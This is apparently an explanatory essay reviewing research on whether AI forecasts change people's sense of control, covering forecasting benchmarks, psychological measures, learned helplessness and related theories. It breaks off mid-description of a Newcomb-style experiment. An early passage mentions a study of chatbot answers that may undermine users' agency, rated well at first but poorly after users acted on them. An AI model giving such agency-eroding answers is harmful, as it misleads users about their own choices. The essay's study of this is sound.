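# Do AI forecasts change people's sense of control over their own futures?

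## AI forecasts, the sense of control and how it is measured

An AI forecast is a statement by an artificial intelligence system about what will happen, or about what a particular person will do. The arrival time in a navigation app is one example. People now also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude about an exam, a marriage or a job, and get back a prediction or a plan that includes predictions. Psychologists have studied for decades how much control people feel they have over their lives, but few studies have yet examined whether relying on AI forecasts changes that feeling, how capable people believe they are, or how well they plan without AI.

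AI forecasts could strengthen or weaken people's sense of control. Someone who learns on Monday that the trains will stop on Thursday can travel on Wednesday, but someone who learns that most applicants like her fail may never apply. Felt control, which is how much people believe they can influence what happens to them, can also differ from actual control, which is how much their actions change the outcome. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for conversations in which the chatbot might undermine a person's agency. Users tended to rate these exchanges well at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on the answers. These ratings don't measure control, but the pattern is a reason to distrust people's first impressions of how a forecast affects them.

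### Three kinds of forecast

A forecast of the world concerns events that its reader cannot influence, such as tomorrow's rain, the traffic at five or the price of heating oil in March. A good forecast helps people prepare, which gives them some control over how these events affect them, such as whether they get wet when it rains.

A forecast about a person predicts what they will choose, or whether they will succeed, separate from a partner or fall ill. Students who took part in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) asked chatbots about exam results, a breakup, the timing of a romance and the fate of a submitted paper. The person reading such a forecast often influences the outcome, so the forecast can change what happens. For example, a forecast of failure may lead a student to study less, or to study more.

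Other forecasts are implicit in plans and advice. Advice to retrain as a teacher implies that retraining will turn out better than staying put, and a twelve-week study plan implies that twelve weeks are enough. These forecasts are easy to miss because they come without a numerical estimate. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting.

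Forecasts also differ in whether they show how the outcome depends on the reader's choices. Suppose a 38-year-old bookkeeper asks a chatbot whether she will be working as a teacher in three years. "45%" is an unconditional forecast, a single figure covering whatever she decides. "60% if you apply this year, 35% if you wait" is a conditional forecast, which shows her how much difference applying makes. Both forecasts can be correct. If the chatbot estimates a 40% chance that she applies this year, the unconditional forecast is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 35% = 45%. That figure averages over her decision, but she can't tell this from the figure alone.

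Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, make a similar distinction in their typology of the personal questions people ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They class a request for a prediction as treating the AI as an "evaluator", which gives the verdict, and a request to project the consequences of several options as treating it as a "strategist", which leaves the choice to the user. They measured what people ask for, but not how asking affects anyone's autonomy or competence.

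### How accurate AI forecasts are, and how common

At the end of 2026, the best AI systems forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. The newest evidence comes from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that runs tournaments between AI bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 times in 100 (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

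By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test, is designed to draw half its questions from public data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction platforms. The human scores date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them.

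Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that extrapolation because the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in practice they work in teams and revise. It also points out that when an older model, GPT-4.5, could see prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated 0.994 with them, which looks like copying. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, but both complaints are fair. The complaint about the old baseline doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournament, which uses current professionals. In July Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus as evidence of a large human lead, but that lead has since nearly disappeared.

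It is much less clear how far this carries over to questions about one's own life. The contests cover public events, and Metaculus's spring round, for instance, scored bots on 297 questions that resolved within a few months, a much shorter period than a career. Most people also ask an ordinary chatbot, not a specialised forecasting system. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that the general models are about six months behind the specialised ones, and expected in November that they would match top humans by the end of the year.

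The more serious gap concerns conditional forecasts, which people need when making decisions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. Alexander adds that even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the person's question. People who apply for teacher training this year may differ from those who wait, for example by having more savings or a sister who teaches. If so, part of the difference between 60% and 35% reflects who applies, and the bookkeeper would not gain all of it by applying. She wants a causal forecast, which compares the same person under two choices. At least one company attempts something like this, but nobody has yet shown how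 well it works.

About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they themselves should do, and 26% of those requests concerned work and careers. The count excludes questions that sought only objective information, so it may miss a bare "will I get the job?", and Claude's users are not a representative sample of the public. Some groups ask far more often. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week and 12% never did, but 87% of this small group used chatbots for some purpose several times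 a week. None of these figures isolates forecasts, though advice usually includes one.

### Five outcomes and their measures

In everyday speech, "control" covers several things that psychologists measure separately. Locus of control, self-efficacy and the sense of agency are beliefs or experiences, and together they make up most of what people mean by feeling in control. Planning skill and actual control are facts about what a person can do and bring about.

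**Locus of control** is a person's general belief about what determines outcomes. People with an internal locus think outcomes depend mostly on their own actions, while people with an external locus attribute them to fate, chance or other people. The psychologist Julian Rotter published the classic scale in 1966. It has 29 pairs of statements, and respondents choose the statement in each pair that is closer to their own view. In one pair, the choice is between the view that people's misfortunes result from their own mistakes and the view that bad luck plays a part. Six pairs are fillers that disguise the scale's purpose. The other 23 give a score from 0 to 23, and a higher score means a more external locus.

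Researchers who need a quicker measure can use the IE-4, a four-item scale that Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, gave to people before and after a short writing task with or without AI. The two internal items are "I'm my own boss" and "If I work hard, I will succeed." The two external items are "Fate often gets in the way of my plans" and "What I do is mainly determined by others," which asks about both work and private life. Respondents rate each item from 1 (does not apply at all) to 5 (applies completely). Fu and colleagues subtracted the average before the task from the average after it and interpreted a positive difference as a shift towards internal control. This interpretation is valid only if the researcher first reverses the scores on the two external items, so that a 5 becomes a 1. Fu and colleagues do not mention this step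 in their description of the scoring.

The IE-4 is a coarse measure for studying forecasts. A one-point change on a single item moves the average by 0.25, and no item concerns a particular decision. The scale also measures a general belief that psychologists expect to be fairly stable. A shift within minutes could reflect a passing mood, and an unchanged score after one session is weak evidence about the effects of a year of use.

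**Self-efficacy** is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task or reach a particular goal. Albert Bandura, the psychologist who introduced the idea in the 1970s, recommended having people rate their confidence that they can do specific tasks of rising difficulty, from 0 (cannot do it at all) to 100 (certain they can). Versions exist for many areas of life. One for career decisions, by Karen Taylor and Nancy Betz, includes an item on how confident people are that they could plan their goals for the next five years. Self-efficacy can differ from locus of control. A student may be sure that hard work pays off for most people and still rate her confidence that she can pass statistics at 20 out of 100.

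**Sense of agency** is the moment-to-moment experience of causing one's own actions and their effects. Researchers can ask people to rate it, but people are poor at reporting something so fleeting, so many studies use an indirect measure called intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras introduced in 2002. Their participants watched a fast clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. On some trials they reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key, and on others where it had been when they heard the tone. Compared with trials that had only a key press or only a tone, they placed the press about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, so the gap felt like about 190 milliseconds. When the researchers instead made the finger twitch by magnetic stimulation of the brain, the effect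 reversed and the two events seemed further apart. The shortening therefore seemed to be a sign of voluntary action.

Not everyone accepts that interpretation. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that people perceive a similar shortening when a machine presses the key, which suggests that the method measures the perception of cause and effect more generally. Intentional binding also works only over short time scales. It can show whether pressing "accept" on an AI's suggestion feels like one's own act, but not whether people feel in control of a decision whose effects arrive two years later.

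**Planning skill** is the ability to anticipate, set steps and adjust them without help. A plan written with a chatbot reflects the combined ability of the person and the chatbot, so people have to be tested without it. Researchers have long used puzzles such as the Tower of London, in which people rearrange coloured balls on pegs to match a pattern in as few moves as possible. These puzzles are easy to score but very different from planning a life. A closer test would give people a realistic task, such as planning a move to another city on a fixed budget, and change one of the conditions halfway through. Raters who do not know which participants had been using AI would then score the results.

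**Actual control** has a simple formula: the probability of the outcome if the person acts, minus its probability if the person does not,

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

If the bookkeeper's conditional forecast is correct as a causal claim, ΔP for applying this year is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. If ΔP were zero, applying this year would not change her chances, however confident she felt. Researchers can estimate ΔP only by comparing groups, because each person either applies or waits, and no one can observe the results of both.

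### One career question, five outcomes

In the invented case, the bookkeeper takes the 60% seriously and follows the chatbot's week-by-week plan for six months. Her self-efficacy rises because the plan breaks the entrance exam into topics she can manage, and her confidence that she can pass goes from 40 to 65. But her locus of control becomes more external, because most of the reasons behind the forecast concerned birth rates and school budgets. Her rating of the item about fate goes from 2 to 3.

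Her sense of agency depends on how she uses the tool. Her application letters feel more like her own when she writes them herself and asks only for comments than when she accepts one suggested sentence after another. She has also stopped planning her own weeks, and her planning skill has fallen. One Sunday, when the exam date has moved and the chatbot is unavailable, she cannot rearrange the remaining topics as she once would have.

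Yet her actual control has probably grown, because the plan included a scholarship deadline that she would have missed. She gained this control by relying on something more capable than herself in one respect, which psychologists call proxy control. Whether the gain is worth losing some planning skill depends on how long she will have the chatbot and how often it is wrong.

If her chance of teaching in three years were instead 35% whether she applied this year or next, applying now would give her no actual control over the outcome. Her self-efficacy, her locus of control and her unaided planning could still all be the same as before. She could not tell the two cases apart by how she felt, and a researcher could not do so from her questionnaires alone.

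### What a study would need

Researchers would have to assign AI forecasts at random to find out whether they change any of these outcomes. People who already feel adrift may consult chatbots more, so a survey finding that frequent users feel less in control would not show which came first. Random assignment is harder than it was a few years ago because about half of American adults already use chatbots, and a group assigned no AI will not stay without it for long. A more practical comparison might give everyone a chatbot and vary what it does. One group would get unconditional forecasts, a second conditional forecasts, and a third help thinking the question through without a forecast.

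The study would need a measure of felt control that suits the decision. The IE-4 could stay as a check on general beliefs about control, but the main measure should ask how much influence people think they have over the forecast outcome, alongside a 0-to-100 rating of how confident they are that they can do what it requires. The study would also need a planning test at the end, with the chatbot switched off for everyone, and a record of what happened to people. The researchers could then compare felt with actual control and check the forecasts against events.

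Such a study would also have to run for months. Researchers can detect a change in mood or in the sense of agency in a single session, but skills and the habit of working things out for oneself fade gradually, through lack of practice. The study would need many participants, because small effects are hard to detect and people drop out of long studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 400 people in each, by the usual rule of n = 16/d² per group, where d is the difference in standard deviations. If a third drop out over six months, they have to enrol 600 per group, or 1,800 for the three-group design.

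## What psychological theory predicts

Psychological theories about losing control predate AI chatbots, and they predict different results for the study just described, so running it could help distinguish between them. The theories rest mostly on experiments with loud noises, electric shocks and rigged tests. Applying them to AI forecasts therefore always takes an inference, and some of these inferences are much safer than others.

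### Learned helplessness and its reversal

In the mid-1960s Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, then graduate students, wanted to explain why dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have ended by jumping a low barrier. They concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, gave this idea a formal definition. An outcome is uncontrollable if

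P(outcome | response) = P(outcome | no response)

for every response the animal could make. In the terms used above, ΔP is zero for all available actions. The word "all" matters for forecasts. A student whose chance of passing stays the same however often she rereads her notes still has control if practice tests would change it.

Seligman and Maier used three groups of eight dogs to separate the effect of shocks from the effect of being unable to stop them. Dogs in the escapable group could end each shock by pressing a panel with the nose. Each dog in the inescapable group was paired with one in the escapable group and received shocks of the same number, length and pattern, but its own panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later, all 24 dogs went into a box where jumping a barrier ended the shock. The dogs from the escapable and no-shock groups learned this readily,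 while six of the eight from the inescapable group never escaped. Pain alone could not explain the difference between the two shocked groups, because they had received identical shocks. But about a third of the roughly 150 dogs that researchers tested after inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969 behaved normally.

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, adapted the design for people. He recruited 96 students who scored clearly internal or clearly external on a locus-of-control questionnaire. One group could stop a loud tone by pressing a button, a second group had a button that did nothing, and a third group skipped this stage. Everyone then tried to stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side of a box. Students who had had the useless button failed on more than half of the 18 trials, against 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for the group that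 skipped the first stage. The useless-button group had also heard the tone for longer in the first stage, five seconds each time against an average of 1.4 seconds for the working-button group. This may have contributed to the difference, although both groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant.

Hiroto's experiment most resembles an AI forecast in the part where he changed only what he told people. He told half the students in each group that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game and he controlled the solution. Students who believed it was a guessing game prevented the tone only 3.2 times on average, compared with 6.1 times for the rest, but they were no more likely to leave it running once it had started. A chatbot that gives users the impression that they can't control an outcome might similarly make them less likely to act in advance,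 without making them give up.

Helplessness can also make it harder to learn from success. In experiments that Maier and Seligman reviewed, students who had heard inescapable noise had to solve about seven anagrams in a row before they noticed that all the anagrams followed one pattern, while other students needed about three. However, in *Effects of experimentally induced expectancies of external control*, Roth and Bootzin (1974) gave some of their 28 students random feedback on learning tasks and expected them to become passive, but these students did more than the others to control a later unpleasant event. Perhaps people try harder after a small loss of control and give up only after a larger one.

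Maier and Seligman, who proposed the theory, made the larger revision themselves in *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016). They wrote that their original theory "got it backward". Passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasant events, and animals learn instead that they have control.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the evidence, most of which comes from male rats that could end tail shocks by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock activates brainstem cells that produce serotonin, and this activity leads to passivity. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects that turning the wheel ends the shock and dampens the activity. When researchers silenced this part of the cortex, the rats still learned to turn the wheel but later behaved as if they had had no control. When researchers activated it during inescapable shock,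 the rats later escaped well when escape was possible. An early experience of control also protected rats against the effects of inescapable shock eight weeks later.

The two versions of the theory imply different risks for people who rely on forecasts. Under the 1976 version, a person could learn from forecasts that her actions make no difference. Under the 2016 version, she could miss the experiences that teach people their actions do make a difference, because an AI system anticipates the problem and plans the response. Even a successful plan might not supply that experience. Turning the wheel protected rats only when they learned it through the brain system that tracks how outcomes depend on actions, not when they learned it as a habit. By analogy, a student who understands why her plan puts practice tests in week three would gain more than one who just ticks off the weeks.

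Applying research on rats and inescapable shock to AI forecasts stretches the analogy. Being able to stop the shock by turning a wheel did not protect female rats, which tended to learn the turning as a habit, and the effects of one session of inescapable shock usually last only two or three days. The theory also concerns things that happen to an animal, whereas a forecast is a statement. Evidence from people suggests that passivity is reversible. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, participants became passive after repeated unpleasant events they could not control, but tried harder to avoid such events in a new situation where they had control.

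### What a single figure hides

Suppose a student has a 60% chance of passing an exam if she studies and a 10% chance if she does not. Of students like her, 40% study. A forecaster who knows all this but not what she will do gives an unconditional forecast of

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 24% + 6% = 30%.

The 30% forecast is correct, but the student's chance of passing is 60% if she studies and 10% if she does not. The forecast also includes a guess about whether she will study, which she probably knows more about than the forecaster does.

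The figure says nothing about how much studying helps. If *a* is the chance of passing with study and *b* the chance without it, every pair that satisfies 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* = 0.3 produces the same forecast:

| Chance if she studies | Chance if she does not | Effect of studying (ΔP) | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | +75 points | 30% |
| 60% | 10% | +50 points | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | none | 30% |
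| 0% | 50% | −50 points | 30% |

In the first row, the student must study to pass. In the third, studying does not affect her chance of passing, so in that respect the exam is uncontrollable in Maier and Seligman's sense. A student who hears only "30%" cannot tell which row she is in, and a discouraged student may well assume the third.

A forecast that gives a student a 60% chance of passing if she studies and a 10% chance if she doesn't shows her how much studying would help. It also helps her decide whether to study. The difference is 50 percentage points, so studying is worthwhile if half the value she places on passing exceeds the value she places on the time and effort it takes. As with the bookkeeper's forecast, this works only if studying causes the difference.

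### Belief in one's ability, and control through others

Learned helplessness concerns whether actions affect outcomes. Bandura (1982), in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, pointed out that people also give up because they doubt they can carry out the action. A student may believe that studying works but that she could never keep it up. She needs practice and confidence, whereas a capable student facing a biased examiner needs a different examiner. A forecast of a 30% chance of passing could apply to either student and would not show which kind of help she needs.

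Bandura also expected people's reactions to depend on how others are doing. He predicted that people who doubt themselves become apathetic when they see that nobody else's efforts succeed, but self-critical and depressed when they see similar people succeeding. If so, being told they have a 30% chance of passing a course should hurt students less when most others on the course have the same chance than when most students like them pass. AI systems can easily produce personalised forecasts that include the second kind of comparison.

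Bandura also examined why people choose proxy control, the kind of reliance that gave the bookkeeper her scholarship deadline. In experiments by Suzanne Miller and her colleagues, people who believed they were less skilled than a partner readily let the partner deal with a threat. They were protected without doing the work, while the partner bore the stress. The drawbacks include what Bandura calls "a vulnerable security that rests on the competencies and favors of others". People who hand over a task because they doubt their ability also get fewer chances to build the skill, which gives them more reason to doubt themselves next time.

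On this theory, someone who has a chatbot anticipate problems and plan her weeks should get better results while the chatbot works and find planning harder without it. She might also give up sooner, which researchers can check by taking AI help away and counting the problems people skip. She need not feel less in control in the meantime, just as a person with a good lawyer may feel entirely in control of a dispute that she could not handle alone.

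A nursing-home experiment suggests that it may matter who carries out a decision. Staff told one group of residents that they were responsible for their own well-being and gave each of them a plant to look after. Another group heard that the staff were responsible for them, and could only tell the staff how to care for the plant. André, Carmon and colleagues (2017) recount in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the residents who did the work themselves became more alert and active, and the others did not. The groups differed in both the message and the task, so the experiment cannot show how much caring for the plant contributed. But if doing the work matters, a person who gives a chatbot her preferences and receives a finished plan is closer to the residents who only gave instructions.

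### Feeling in control by knowing what is coming

Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder argued in *Changing the World and Changing the Self* (1982) that psychologists had defined control too narrowly. People try to change the world to suit themselves (primary control), but they also adjust themselves to fit the world (secondary control). In one form of secondary control, called predictive control, a person who expects a bad result can lower her hopes to protect herself from disappointment, even if she cannot change the result. A forecast can serve either kind of control. A student told she has a 30% chance of passing may use that number to decide how hard to work, or to prepare herself for failing.

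People may reject success to avoid disappointment. Rothbaum and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment by David Mettee, whose participants failed one test, did well on a second, and could then change their correct answers on the second. Participants who expected an interview that would probably confirm their earlier failure rejected their success more than those who expected no further assessment. Those who thought the interview was certain to confirm the failure kept their correct answers, presumably because they had no hopes left to protect. Other psychologists explained similar behaviour as a way of securing an excuse. Arthur Frankel and Melvin Snyder found in 1978 that after people had worked on unsolvable problems, they tried less hard on a moderately difficult task than on one they believed to be extremely difficult, which simple helplessness does not easily explain. On either explanation,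 a middling forecast such as 30% could reduce effort more than a hopeless one.

Being able to predict an unpleasant event without being able to control it may make people feel better or worse. Rothbaum and colleagues cite experiments in which people who heard loud noise at regular intervals afterwards made fewer errors than people who heard the same noise at random times. But Bandura noted that people who know when something unpleasant will happen, and can do nothing about it, become more stressed as it approaches. He thought both effects were possible, because knowing when the event will happen also tells people when they are safe. An AI forecast of redundancies in June might therefore make someone calmer over the winter but more stressed in May.

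In a related theory called compensatory control, Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed in 2008 that people whose personal control is threatened seek reassurance that the world is orderly, for example by believing more strongly in a controlling God or supporting a strong government. An AI system that appears to know what will happen could offer the same reassurance. The theory implies that people consult forecasts because they already feel out of control, which reverses the usual causal question. However, later attempts to replicate some of its central findings failed, including a 2018 study in the United States and the Netherlands on belief in a controlling God.

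### Defying a forecast, and making it come true

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, which says that when something threatens a freedom people believe they have, they want to restore it. They may do what they feel pressure not to do, value it more, or become angry at the source of the threat. The reaction is stronger when the freedom matters more to them. A forecast of rain threatens no freedom, but a student told "you will drop this course by March" may feel that the decision is no longer hers, and she may stay on partly to prove the forecast wrong.

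André and colleagues suggested, in a review they described as speculative, that predictive algorithms could provoke reactance by undermining people's sense of autonomy. They also raised the opposite possibility, that people who believe an algorithm can predict their preferences may use this as an excuse to give in to temptation. Experimenters have since tested both kinds of response by telling people that a machine could foresee their choices. A person who always defies a forecast may feel in control, even though the forecast determines her choice just as it would if she always complied.

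People who comply with a false forecast can also make it true. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 and illustrated it with a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money.

The exam shows how hard a self-fulfilling prophecy can be to detect. Suppose that low forecasts discourage students, so that the share who study equals the pass rate they have just heard. If the forecaster announces 20%, then 20% study, and the pass rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Anyone who checked the forecast against the results would call it accurate, even though 40% would have studied and 30% would have passed without an announcement. A system that learned from results could reach the 20% forecast by itself. If it first announced 30%, only 25% would pass. If it then announced 25%, only 22.5% would pass, and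 its forecasts would keep falling towards 20%.

If low forecasts alarmed students into working, the result would be better. Suppose the share who study is 100% minus the forecast. The forecast that comes true is then 40%, because 60% of students study and 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. Both response rules are invented, and no one knows which is closer to how people treat a chatbot's answer. Under either rule, a student who studies has a 60% chance of success and one who doesn't has a 10% chance, however many others study, unless the exam admits only a fixed number.

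### Véliz's case against prediction, and the best reply

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes the broadest argument that forecasts reduce people's control. Her book *Prophecy* (2026) covers predictions from ancient oracles to AI, and much of it concerns power. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, she writes that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge".

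Véliz's argument covers both institutions and individuals. Institutions use predictions to decide who gets a loan, a job, an apartment or an organ transplant, as the University of Oxford notes in *From Ancient Oracles to AI*. Such a prediction can bring about what it predicts. An applicant who is denied a loan because a model expects her business to fail loses the chance to prove the model wrong. Individuals can also help make predictions come true by treating them as facts. People who do this hand over their freedom and turn possibilities into destiny, according to a digest of the book's ideas, Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*. Véliz therefore values uncertainty, because people can still influence what becomes of them as long as the future is uncertain, according to a longer summary, Next Big Idea Club's *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*.

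The inference from uncertainty to freedom is weak, because control depends on how much a person's actions change the outcome, and uncertainty is a poor guide to that. The result of a coin toss is as uncertain as a two-way result can be, yet nobody can influence it. A student who is certain to pass if she studies and certain to fail if she does not has complete control over her result, with no uncertainty about the consequences of her choice.

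The best reply to Véliz is the stronger claim that people need foresight to act freely at all. Decades after the dog experiments, Seligman (2013) described thinking about the future as producing and weighing conditionals of the form "If X, then Y". On this view, people choose by comparing what would follow from each option, and good conditional forecasts let them compare more options or compare them better. Decision theory partly supports this reply. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected result of an ideally rational decision, since the decision-maker can always ignore it.

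Real people are not ideal in this way, and Véliz's case is strongest on this point. A discouraging figure can make a student try less even if she would be better off ignoring it. Other people may also act on the forecast, and the loan applicant cannot undo the lender's decision by ignoring the model. Conditional forecasts raise another problem because someone has to choose the conditions. A chatbot that compares applying for teacher training this year with waiting gives the user a better view of those options, but she may overlook a third, such as working as a classroom assistant first, if the chatbot never mentions it.

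### Where the theories conflict

The theories disagree most about how a discouraging forecast affects effort. Learned helplessness implies that people try less, especially when the forecast makes success look hopeless. Predictive control also implies that people try less, but that a 30% chance of success reduces effort more than a 3% chance, because moderate odds leave room for disappointment. Reactance implies that some people try harder, especially when the forecast concerns their own choices. An experiment could test these predictions by giving people a forecast of a 3%, 30% or 70% chance of success at the same task and measuring how long they work at it.

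People's sense of control may not rise and fall with their effort. If Rothbaum and colleagues are right, a student who has resigned herself to failing may feel calm and prepared, and may score high on a vague question about feeling in control. Researchers therefore need to ask separately whether she thinks she can influence the result and whether she feels ready for it. Otherwise they will mistake predictive control for confidence that she can change the result.

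The choice between conditional and unconditional forecasts bears most directly on Véliz's argument. If she is right that relying on prediction is itself the problem, people who get conditional forecasts should feel and act less free than people who get help thinking without any forecast. If the reply to her is right, they should feel and act at least as free, and any damage should come mainly from unconditional forecasts that give a single figure.

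Bandura's account implies that planning skill and self-efficacy suffer when people hand over their planning for months, even if every forecast is accurate and conditional. The revised theory of helplessness suggests an exception for people who work out for themselves how the result depends on what they do. Compensatory control theory implies that much of the link between heavy use and low felt control exists because people who already feel little control use chatbots more, so the link should shrink when researchers assign the forecasts at random.

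## Experiments on people told that they can be predicted

Experimenters can test some of these theories without a working forecaster. They tell people that someone or something can foresee the future, or foresee their next choice, and then record how people feel or what they choose. Most of these experiments have recorded choices. Those that measured people's sense of control were about psychic powers, so they apply to AI forecasts only by analogy.

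### Psychic foresight and felt control

Compensatory control theory implies that people who feel powerless will like the idea of a predictable future. Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey (2013), in *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition*, tested this with 85 first-year psychology students (their abstract gives 87). Each student wrote about a time when they had control or a time when they had none. They then rated four statements, such as "Some psychics can accurately predict the future", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Students who recalled having no control averaged 2.75 and the others 2.17 (p = 0.029), a difference of about half a standard deviation. On average, both groups disagreed with the statements.

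Greenaway and colleagues then tested the reverse effect, of belief in precognition (the supposed ability to sense future events) on felt control. Fifty-three people on a university campus took part. Some read the abstract of a 2011 paper in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence for precognition, and others read the abstract of a rebuttal. Everyone then rated three statements, including "I am in control of my own life". People who had read that precognition exists averaged 5.37, against 4.75 for those who had read that it does not (p = 0.046). Nobody read a neutral text, so Bem's abstract may have raised felt control or the rebuttal may have lowered it.

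The last experiment fixed this. A new group of 132 students did the recall task and then read Bem's abstract, the rebuttal or an abstract about monkeys. Their average felt control, again on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

| What students recalled | Read that precognition exists | Read that it does not | Read about monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having no control | 5.76 | 5.19 | 5.21 |
| Having control | 5.18 | 5.36 | 5.49 |

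Reading that precognition exists raised felt control by about half a point, but only among students who had recalled having no control. Greenaway and colleagues conclude that belief in foresight restores a lost sense of control. The table only partly supports that conclusion. Among students who read about monkeys, those who had recalled having no control felt only slightly less in control than the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), so there was little lost control to restore. The students who had recalled having no control and then read Bem's abstract also ended up feeling more in control than every other group. Restoring lost control should only have brought them level with the others.

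The samples were also small. By the rule of n = 16/d², detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 64 people per group. The campus experiment had about 26 per group and the last experiment about 22. The three main results have p-values of 0.029, 0.046 and 0.036, all just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Real effects of this size, tested in samples this small, would usually produce more varied results, some clearly significant and others not significant.

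Even if the effect is real, psychic foresight differs from an AI forecast in an important way. Bem claimed that humans have this ability, so a reader could imagine using it herself to avoid an accident, whereas an AI forecast of what she will do comes from someone else's machine. Greenaway and colleagues also suspected that the boost might be short-lived, and that people might feel even less in control if events later proved the belief wrong.

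### Attempts to replicate compensatory control

Researchers have repeatedly tried to reproduce one part of this picture, the claim that losing control makes people believe in something that restores order. In the best-known version, which had about nine people per group, Kay and colleagues (2008) reported that people who had recalled an event they could not control believed more strongly in a controlling God. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2018), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers, Kay and colleagues repeated the experiment with 829 people, having committed in advance to their methods and analysis. Wagenmakers had also co-written the rebuttal that Greenaway's participants read.

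Hoogeveen and colleagues did not find that recalling an uncontrollable event strengthened belief in a controlling God. In the Netherlands, people who had recalled an uncontrollable event rated this belief at 2.55 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.76 for those who had recalled a controllable one. In the United States the averages were 3.37 and 3.20. The Dutch data were about 5 times as likely if the recall task had no effect as if it strengthened belief, and the American data about 11 times as likely. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more in a controlling God, but the Dutch participants showed no such link, and a correlation can't show whether the feeling or the belief came first.

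FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists this as the only replication of Kay's study and records it as a failure. Hoogeveen and colleagues, however, counted seven earlier tests within larger studies. Most of these tests provided weak evidence individually, but their pooled results had seemed to support the effect.

A related effect has also been hard to replicate. Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, reported six experiments in which people who lacked control were more likely to see images in visual noise, perceive conspiracies and develop superstitions. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments and found no effect of threatening people's control on magical thinking, belief in conspiracy theories,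 paranormal beliefs or the tendency to sense the presence of another being. They also reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis and found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. Correcting for it lowered the average correlation from about 0.26 to 0.19.

These failures may mean that losing control does not push people towards belief in an ordered world, or that writing a paragraph about a remembered event does not change how much control people feel they have. In the second case, these experiments hardly test the theory. Van Elk and Lodder lean towards the second explanation, and the results from participants who read about monkeys in Greenaway's last experiment give it some support. Either explanation weakens the two Greenaway experiments that used this recall task. The campus experiment did not use it, and none of these replications tested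 whether belief in foresight makes people feel more in control. That claim is therefore still open, but the evidence for it comes mainly from 53 people.

### An AI predictor and two boxes

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on AI predictions of people's own choices. The four preregistered online studies had 1,305 participants and used a task from Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

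Participants see two boxes. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains either $3 or nothing, and participants can take Box B alone or both boxes. They read that an AI system has already predicted their choice. If it predicted that they would take only Box B, there is $3 in that box. If it predicted that they would take both, Box B is empty. They don't learn what the AI predicted until they have chosen, and nothing they do can change the contents. Their bonus depends on the choice and the prediction together:

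| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

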